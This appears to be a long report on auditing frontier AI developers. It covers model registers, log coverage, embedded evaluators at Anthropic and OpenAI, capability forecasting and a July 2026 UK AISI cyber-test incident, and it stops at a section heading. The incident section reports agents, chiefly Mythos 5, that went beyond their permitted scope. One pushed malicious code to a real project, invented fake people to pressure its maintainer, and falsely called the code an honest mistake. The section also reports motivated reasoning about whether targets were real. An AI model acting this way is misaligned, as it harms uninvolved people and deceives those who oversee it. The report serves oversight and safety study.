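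METR acknowledges that a company could leave the exercise silently at any point before approving the use of its non-public information. METR also set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, partly to keep good working relationships, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Under California's rule, by contrast, a large developer cannot quietly withdraw, but nobody outside the state government can check its summaries.

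Companies have also begun to publish incident reports themselves. In September 2026, OpenAI released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. This is more than SB 53 makes public, but OpenAI decides what to include.

### Brussels, New York and Washington

Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that disclosures under the Act go directly to regulators, while California's reports are public. Under commitment 8 of the code, a signatory's board receives the results of the company's assurance work on systemic risks. The board can order the company to stop using a model, a power that SB 53 does not give California's Office of Emergency Services.

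The EU rules have a gap at this stage. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before it puts them on the market. A developer could argue that this exception covers an unreleased model that helps its researchers build the next one. The argument would be weaker if the model also wrote code for products already on sale.

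New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It sets up an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, but neither deadline helps if the company never notices the incident.

*The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in Transformer, describes the three main proposals before Congress in early December 2026, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so that check alone would come too late to cover the company's internal use of it. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. Representative Lori Trahan's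 FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards for developers.

### Three objectives for internal models

A developer could satisfy SB 53 with either careful or superficial work, so an auditor would need narrower criteria. The numbers in these three objectives are illustrative.

| Subject | Control objective | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | By the end of its first day of internal use, every frontier model is on a register with its owner, users and permissions | Jobs from the chips' usage records, which the auditor traces back to the register |
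| Assessment | Nobody outside the training and test teams uses a model until a named executive has signed an assessment of the risks of internal use | The time of the signature and the time of the first request from any other account |
| Logging | The company keeps at least 99.9 percent of its models' internal output for a year, and a monitor checks all of it | The servers' own count of output, which the auditor compares with the logs, and marked test requests |

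An auditor who starts from the register can confirm only that the listed models exist. To find unlisted models, the auditor has to start from the chips' computing records. The auditor could draw 59 jobs at random from these records, identify the weights each job loaded, and look for their hash on the register. If all 59 jobs loaded listed weights, the auditor can be 95 percent confident that unlisted models account for less than 5 percent of jobs. That is a weak result if one unlisted model could do great harm, but comparing hashes takes little computation, so the auditor could check every job in the quarter instead.

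The company would also have to decide what counts as a model. Training software saves many copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during a run, and a register of them all would be of little use. One workable rule would be to list a checkpoint once someone uses it for anything except training or testing it. The test would still miss weights on a computer that the usage records don't cover.

The assessment objective replaces California's term "extensively" with a definite event, the first request from outside the training and test teams. A company that found this too strict might allow small trials, but it shouldn't define "small" by the number of people, because one engineer can run a thousand agents. A limit on computing time combined with a ban on access to production systems would be harder to get around.

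An auditor can compare two times in minutes, but the comparison doesn't show whether the assessment was any good. Judging that runs into all the difficulties with elicitation again. The objective also wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face if the agents were still in training or testing, since both happen before the signature. The company needs a separate control for those stages, one that limits what the test environment can reach.

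To check that the logs are complete, the auditor needs a count of the models' output from a source other than the logs. If the servers generated 10 billion words in a day and the logs hold 9.99 billion, coverage is 99.9 percent and 10 million words are missing. The cause of the gap matters more than its size. An overloaded server that occasionally drops a record is a minor problem, but if all the missing words came from one research cluster that nobody connected to the logs, the company has no logs of what its models did there.

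Marked requests can reveal such a cluster. The auditor sends harmless marked requests through every known route to a model (the chat window, the coding tool, the scheduled jobs) and looks for each one in the logs. By the 3/n rule, 300 random requests with none missing would put the failure rate below 1 percent. The test depends on the inventory, because a route that no one listed won't receive a marked request.

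Logs also let a company search for problems it missed at the time. The Next Web reports that Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts and found four models that had reached the open internet during evaluations. One had uploaded a malicious software package, and another had attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. The stored transcripts let Anthropic trace all four cases to evaluations built by the same outside partner. But such a search can't find incidents in parts of the company that keep no transcripts.

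### Evaluators with a desk

A company's internal auditors could run most of these tests. In Gomez and colleagues' scheme, the tests are system-level audits, and ordinary IT and security audit skills transfer well to those. But internal auditors report to the board, and the public and other companies never see their work. Gomez and colleagues found that external assurance largely did not cover risks from internal use before release.

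In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published (METR, 2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

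Anthropic put the promise into effect on 15 October with *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the terms. Six METR employees have company computers, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. They don't see customer data or legally privileged material. Anthropic normally withholds the architecture of its models, because the evaluators also work with other companies and a leak would be damaging. Anthropic encourages staff to speak to the six as they would to a colleague who works on the same risks.

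OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe two of the agreements. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further terms.

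| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, with no end date in the announced terms | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, for six weeks | Six people, for four months |
| Scope | Training, safeguards and incidents across the company | OpenAI's own alignment tests, on a handful of models | Whether models try to subvert oversight in training, tests and internal use |
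| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls its report but cannot publish results on internal-only models | Two public reports |
| Redaction | Only categories set in advance, but Anthropic decides what falls within them | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable |
| What the evaluator may say about limits | What access it had and whether the redactions were reasonable | Which requests OpenAI refused and how this affected the conclusions | How redactions weakened the conclusions |

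METR's first assignment at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than oversight.

METR's terms at Anthropic would let it test all three control objectives, since none of the excluded categories covers the register, the signatures or the logs. The scopes at OpenAI are narrower. Apollo Research will assess, among other claims, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. If the logs covered only 90 percent of that use, a search that found no attempts would leave the other 10 percent unexamined, so Apollo would first need to establish how much of the use the logs cover. None of the scopes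 that Mowshowitz quotes includes a check that OpenAI's list of internal models is complete.

Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to the "employee-level" access that Altman promised, as quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The ban on publishing results about internal-only models withholds the results that the public most lacks, but the full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could act on them. Transluce plans a broader assessment in early 2027. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, in Apollo's view, OpenAI had also narrowed Apollo's pilot. The limits might leave Apollo unable to determine whether models can act against users.

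A financial auditor who met such restrictions would have to decline to give an opinion. The evaluators publish what they can and explain what they could not examine. This is weaker than an audit but much better than silence, provided that they use their right to give that explanation. METR did so in November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns how far AI has sped up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR reported this at the top and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers could see how much of the conclusion rested on trust.

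### Independence and precision

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic can end its contract with METR, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Gyges also doubts that METR would meet the independence rules for accountants.

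The point about authority is hard to answer, but the evidence on independence is more mixed. On 20 October, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report, which it had begun under older terms that gave Anthropic a veto. According to 春夏冬, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards. It also found the company's monitoring weaker than the public information suggested. Anthropic redacted nothing. An evaluator that depended too heavily on Anthropic's goodwill would probably have written a gentler review, though METR's admissions about the four-company exercise show that the pressure exists.

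Funding is a related weakness. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for evaluations, although it would prefer a pooled or government fund, which does not yet exist. Anthropic is also discussing arrangements under which METR and other non-profits would use their own money. OpenAI provides Transluce with computing, equipment and a temporary workspace, but no other payment.

Evaluators also disagree about what they should be doing. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or falsify developers' specific safety claims, much as an auditor checks a control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra, who works with METR, replies in effect that companies' claims about loss of control are too general for anyone to confirm or disprove. Cotra would rather have outsiders investigate open questions and publish as much evidence as possible.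 That approach seems right for loss of control. But the objectives for the register, the signature and the logs are precise enough to audit now, and investigators of the larger questions would need reliable logs anyway.

### Talking to evaluators

Much of what an evaluator learns comes from talking to staff. An engineer who mentions an unlogged cluster can save the evaluator weeks of searching. Staff's answers are the weakest kind of audit evidence on their own, but they often show where to look for stronger evidence.

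On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke policies on sensitive information, and it denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he had been told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, but that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

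The public record does not show who is right. A company may punish an employee who breaks reasonable confidentiality rules, even if the employee gave the information to an evaluator. But whoever is right, other staff who are unsure what they may tell METR now have a good reason to say less, and an evaluator would find it hard to measure how much they leave out.

SB 53 protects whistleblowers inside AI companies, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes, but the protection covers only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with power to investigate. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators, so a researcher who raised a danger only with METR might have to rely on other laws or on the wording of OpenAI's contract with METR.

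OpenAI's November terms cover evaluators' conversations with staff, mainly to control what evaluators publish. Apollo Research cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The attestations resemble the written statements that financial auditors collect from managers, and requiring them may prevent an evaluator from publishing a misunderstanding. The rule also lets OpenAI block publication of anything that only its staff can confirm, although Apollo may disclose that it asked for an attestation and did not get one.

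A company could reduce the doubt by writing down which subjects staff may discuss with evaluators, promising not to punish anyone who stays within them, and letting the evaluators choose whom to interview. An auditor could then compare the evaluators' interview requests with the interviews that took place.

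## Unpredictable capability gains: Claude Mythos Preview and the speed-up at Anthropic

An auditor can learn from a complete register and complete logs which models a company uses and what those models have done, but not what they could do if asked. Companies rely on tests for that, and they can test only for abilities that someone has thought of.

A capability gain can surprise a company in two ways. An ability that the company already tests for may arrive earlier than anyone forecast, or the model may be able to do something that nobody has a test for. Most of the recent evidence is about abilities arriving early, and hacking is the best-documented case.

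### What Mythos Preview could do

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model unusually good at attacking software. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the American think tank CSIS, the model found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser without human help. A zero-day is a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about yet, so no fix exists. The model also combined several flaws into longer attacks.

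Anthropic did not release the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in their own software, and offered up to $100 million in usage credits. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, calls this differential access, meaning that defenders get a dangerous tool before attackers do.

An auditor could test the restriction by comparing the list of approved organisations with the accounts that sent requests. Judging how long such a restriction will stay useful is harder, because it loses most of its value once a competitor releases a model equally good at hacking.

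The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks and a smaller one in "capture the flag" exercises, where the attacker must find text hidden in a target system. But the institute could not tell whether the model could do meaningful damage to well-defended systems, as Quinn reported for the technology site DIGIT.

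### Seven months ahead of trend

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review by a research group that tracks AI progress, separates two skills an attacker needs: finding a flaw in a program and writing an exploit, the code that uses the flaw.

Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index of exploit-writing ability and fitted a straight line to the scores of leading models since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. A company relying on the trend would have expected a model this good in about November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

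Some people had concluded from earlier results that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal. Epoch AI gives two reasons for this. Some testers had used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Glasswing participants received a much stronger version. Several benchmarks were also saturated, meaning that the best models already scored near the maximum and a better model could not score much higher. A developer could make either mistake with its own safety tests, and an auditor would still find records showing that it had run every test on time.

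The evidence on finding flaws is less clear, because no unsaturated benchmark measures it. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious recorded vulnerabilities was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Glasswing also greatly increased spending on finding flaws, so older models might have found many of the same ones with the same budget. In curl, a heavily checked software library whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's main practical advantages at finding flaws are fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious.

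Mowshowitz argued in *Claude Mythos #3* that the model did not break the trend after accounting for its larger size and the time that had passed, although the renewed ability to build larger models was effectively a break in itself. If so, Anthropic could have partly foreseen the gain, because a developer knows its next model's size before testing it.

### Sudden abilities and sudden scores

Researchers had already argued about whether such gains are predictable. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On some arithmetic problems, for example, models scored close to zero up to a certain size and then improved sharply.

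Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. Many of the tests gave no credit for an answer with even one wrong digit. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit on arithmetic problems, the models improved smoothly.

Simple arithmetic reproduces the effect. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰.

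| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

A model's ability to finish a whole task seems to appear suddenly, even though its ability to do each step grows steadily. Small samples make the jump look more sudden than it is. In one of the AI Security Institute's simulated networks, Mythos Preview completed the entire attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed all ten. But a model that succeeds in a quarter of its attempts has about a 6 percent chance of failing ten in a row, so zero out of ten is weak evidence that a model lacks the ability.

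Schaeffer and colleagues' argument gives developers a better way to forecast, but harm can still arrive suddenly when the underlying skill grows smoothly. In a cyberattack, the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, because an attacker who completes nine steps out of ten may gain nothing. A developer should therefore record both the steps completed, as an early warning, and the attacks completed, as a measure of present danger.

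Later work left the question partly open. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) found that some abilities improved sharply only once a model's error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even with smoother scoring. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning smaller models on a task can reveal an ability before it would otherwise appear. In some cases they could predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computing power would have it. This method is useful for forecasting the abilities of the next model, but not those of a model several generations away.

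In a separate analysis, Epoch AI fitted several curves to each of four measures of general capability and compared how well each curve predicted results that were not used to fit it. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A forecaster who had extended the older, slower trend would have underestimated the gains.

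### How METR measured the speed-up

Acceleration is a bigger problem for a control than a single model that arrives early, because it makes every later model arrive ahead of the old forecast. METR looked for acceleration inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the evidence: about 15 interviews with staff, and internal data on benchmarks, computing power for training, headcount and use of AI.

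The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The explanatory page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a statistical method that places models and benchmarks on one scale, even if not every model has taken every test. To detect acceleration, an analyst fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to those after it, then divides the second slope by the first. If scores rose by 10 points a year before the date and 19 points a year afterwards, the speed-up would be 1.9.

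METR's estimates compare progress since October 2025 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

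The estimates vary so much partly because the index has no natural unit. How much progress a given gain represents depends on how difficulty is assumed to be distributed across tasks. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that METR found most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, and that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Anthropic also had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger.

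Data on unreleased models made a lasting increase in pace more plausible. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, with the same pace before and after it. The newer internal models continue the steeper trend. Outsiders who see only public releases would have to wait longer to tell a single jump from a lasting increase in pace.

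METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the speed-up. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026 and that other factors were more important in late 2025. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more.

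Other figures for AI's contribution are much higher. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and code is only an input to research, so the amount shipped doesn't measure how good the next model is.

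Still, a large gain for researchers is compatible with models improving only twice as fast. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If computing power and better algorithms each used to contribute half of progress, and growth in computing power has not changed, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double. Finding better algorithms also takes both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, tripling output through extra labour alone takes nine times as much labour. Cotra uses a range of four to nine times, then raises the estimate to perhaps ten because researchers find the easiest ideas first. The result depends heavily on these assumptions, but it shows why an auditor shouldn't compare the staff's 12 directly with METR's 2.

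Anthropic's redactions covered intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The concern about helping other developers is reasonable, especially for anyone who thinks AI development is already too fast. But the redactions also mean that the public can check the benchmark estimate much better than the explanation for it.

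### A threshold met by expectation

The size of the speed-up matters because Anthropic's policy has a threshold for it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to reach it. A model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the company could "observe or expect" the pace of progress to double, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline rate. The doubling counts only if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

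In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion in May but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as negative. It had also overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated by the August report, so more of the case rested on trends. The public version of the report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic added that the speed-up could plausibly exceed two, but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low.

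METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then. Cotra, who did not work on the project, read the later assessment as evidence that Anthropic had crossed it.

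Part of the disagreement is about the baseline. Under its policy, Anthropic compares the current pace with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much, and with the pace it would expect without AI. A 1.9-fold increase over an average period could be a smaller increase over the fastest one. An auditor could settle this part of the dispute if Anthropic fixed the baseline dates and the method of analysis in advance.

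Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing dated 10 November for its planned share sale, then declared the threshold met. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the filing concerns the direction of the company's research, while the card concerns one model.

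It makes sense to let expectations trigger a safeguard because by the time benchmark scores show faster progress, the research behind them is finished and its results may already be helping to build the next model. Anthropic admitted in an earlier amendment that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it happened, a mistake that waiting for observed proof would have repeated.

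But an auditor can't check a forecast against a record of past events, and Zinner points out that the filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. It is also less clear what Anthropic must do once the threshold is met. The policy describes plans to record critical development activity and have AI search the records for security threats, to assess models' alignment systematically and to pursue ambitious security research. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

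A company could make its forecasts auditable without making them public. It would publish a hash of each forecast before training a model, then show the text to an auditor once the results are in. The auditor could use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed the forecast, then check whether the predicted ranges were as reliable as the company claimed. If a company makes 20 independent forecasts with 90 percent ranges, about two results should fall outside their ranges. Five or more would do so only about 4 percent of the time if the ranges were right. The auditor would need forecasts for several models, because a model that scores higher than expected on one benchmark will probably do so on others too.

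### Test intervals and safety margins

A company that can't forecast a gain exactly can still leave room for one. If a measure of ability doubles every T months, then over t months it grows by a factor of

2^(t/T)

If a company tests its models quarterly, a measure that doubles every six months grows 1.4-fold between tests, and one that doubles every three months grows twofold. The company has to act before the measure gets within that factor of the danger level. It has to act even earlier to leave time to put safeguards in place and to allow for a model that is more capable than the trend predicts.

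The table below shows the score at which the company should start to act if the danger level is 100, safeguards take six weeks to install, and the jump is as large as the one Epoch AI estimated for Mythos Preview. The numbers are illustrative.

| What the margin covers | Doubling every six months | Doubling every three months |
|---|---|---|
| Three months between tests | 1.4-fold; act at 71 | 2-fold; act at 50 |
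| Also six weeks to install safeguards | 1.7-fold; act at 59 | 2.8-fold; act at 35 |
| Also a model seven months ahead of trend | 3.8-fold; act at 26 | 14-fold; act at 7 |

Anthropic's first policy applied a sixfold buffer to computing power. A margin of that size would be enough for everything in the slower column but far too small in the faster one. A company that keeps its margin fixed while progress speeds up therefore weakens its control.

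These growth rates are plausible. METR's time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take a person. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis, reports that METR previously estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, but that recent growth was about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. A single release can bring a more abrupt increase. Understanding AI reports that in February 2026 METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. The whole doubling could have happened between two quarterly tests.

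More frequent tests reduce the margin a company needs, but only to a point. With monthly tests in the faster column, the company would still have to act at 11, because the jump and the six weeks remain. If every new model scores above 11, the rule amounts to treating each one as dangerous until tests show otherwise. This is expensive, but Anthropic did roughly the same with Claude Opus 4.

An auditor could check the dates of the tests, recalculate the margin from recent growth, and confirm that the test still has room above the best score. The last check matters because a margin doesn't help if the test is saturated and every new model scores 90. It is also becoming more important. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concluded from METR's tests of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder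 to measure.

### Retesting after a change

Reviews held only on fixed dates will miss some capability gains because models improve at irregular times. Mythos Preview was roughly equal to GPT-5.5 until further training made it much stronger. New tools can have a similar effect without any change to the weights. For example, a model that could only describe an attack can try it once it has a terminal.

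A workable control objective is that a model's test results stop being valid when the company trains it further, gives it new tools or permissions, or substantially increases the computing power it can use on a task. Until the company retests it, the model keeps only the access it had before the change. An auditor could sample changes from the engineering records and check that each was followed by a test of the same weights with the same tools. The company would need a quick test for minor changes, because without one its engineers would soon start to describe every change as minor.

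This goes further than COSO's Principle 9, on significant change, in two respects. COSO leaves the company to decide which changes are significant, while the objective lists them. COSO's principle also depends on someone noticing a change, and acceleration may never appear as a single event. Each new model could be only a little better than the last, while the interval between releases shrinks from five months to four to three. Staff who assessed each release separately could approve them all without noticing that the company's margins had become too small. The company should therefore also carry out a new assessment when a trend speeds up or a score falls outside its forecast range.

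### Abilities without a test

Intervals and margins don't help with an ability that nobody measures. A company also needs controls that work without knowing what the ability is, such as limits on who can use a new model and what the model can access. The pause in general releases that Anthropic announced on 30 November is one such control. It keeps unknown abilities from the public along with known ones, but it does not stop Anthropic's own staff from using the models.

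A limited trial can also reveal abilities that no one thought to test. Suppose a small group gives a new model 30,000 varied tasks in a confined environment, and reviewers examine all of its work and find no unexpected dangerous behaviour. By the 3/n rule, the rate of such behaviour on tasks like these is probably below one in 10,000. If the model then does a million similar tasks a day, there could still be up to 100 cases daily. Reviewers might also fail to recognise a dangerous ability they had never seen before, and ordinary users might never prompt the model to show it.

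## Loss of control and scheming: the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well seven frontier models could break into simulated computer networks. During the test, some of the agents went onto the real internet and tried to deceive and attack people who had nothing to do with the exercise, which AISI had not set out to measure.

### What the agents did

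UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a challenge in which each agent had to find a protected piece of data, the "flag", inside a simulated network. AISI ran the challenge 122 times, including 43 with Claude Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber requests. At the time, evaluators commonly did both to find the limits of what a model could do.

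In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the Mythos 5 actions came from nine of the model's 43 runs, about one in five.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the agent then concluded its target got software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It chose a project there without properly checking that the project was connected to the target, and proposed a change containing malicious code. This is a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker corrupts software that the real target will later install.

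The agent invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the change. When an outside developer warned that the code was malicious, the agent called the problem an honest mistake, pretended to fix it and tried to add the code again. It stopped only when it reached the limit on how much text it could generate. The maintainer never accepted the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

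The agents' unauthorised activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July, when general monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system. The team ended every run within an hour. Nobody had built a monitor for the evaluation itself. In the worst run, the safeguard that worked was human review of the code before it was accepted.

AISI made mistakes that contributed. Some agents had faulty instructions that barred them from the network they needed for the intended solution, and XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of ten such runs. But agents also targeted outsiders in some runs with correct instructions. AISI had not explicitly told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because until then it had not been clear that models needed that instruction after alignment training, which aims to make them reliably act as people intend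 and respect the limits they are given. AISI also admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider internet access as models became more capable. COSO's Principle 9, on significant change, would have given an auditor grounds to raise that issue before July.

### Replays with extra facts

Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise, so it might have made an honest mistake about where the exercise ended. AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), tested this explanation by replaying the attack.

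On long tasks, a model can't fit everything in its context window, so it periodically writes a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They also added as many as 16 facts suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the agent was on the real internet.

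The researchers used each version of the summary in two ways. In the first, the model continued its task for up to 50 turns while a simulator without internet access generated the responses to its actions, so no action reached the outside world. In the second, the researchers asked the model directly about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise. Each model did 25 continuations at each of nine levels, from no added facts to all 16.

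With about four facts added, Mythos 5 usually answered, correctly, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with all 16 added, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs.

An explicit ban worked much better. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued the attack in three of 25 trials, down from all 25. A written ban is therefore a useful control that is easy to add, but three failures in 25 is a poor result for a serious risk, and with so few trials the true failure rate could be as high as about 28 percent. Operators would normally put a ban in the model's main instructions, where it might be more effective than in a summary.

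Other models had the same gap between answers and conduct. The researchers compared seven models, and six often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of the gap depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

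Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. It inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such a file. It also argued that a proper exercise would never send an agent against a stranger, so this stranger had to be part of the exercise. This argument already assumes that the attack was part of the exercise. Sometimes the model even cited the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were artificial.

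Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training favoured models whose conclusions helped them finish their tasks, whether or not the conclusions were true. They had no access to the training process and describe their evidence for this explanation as relatively indirect.

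Anthropic had found similar reasoning in incidents during its own cyber tests. In those incidents, Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. The reasoning was more excusable there than in AISI's test, where the internet access was intentional.

### Deception in the service of the task

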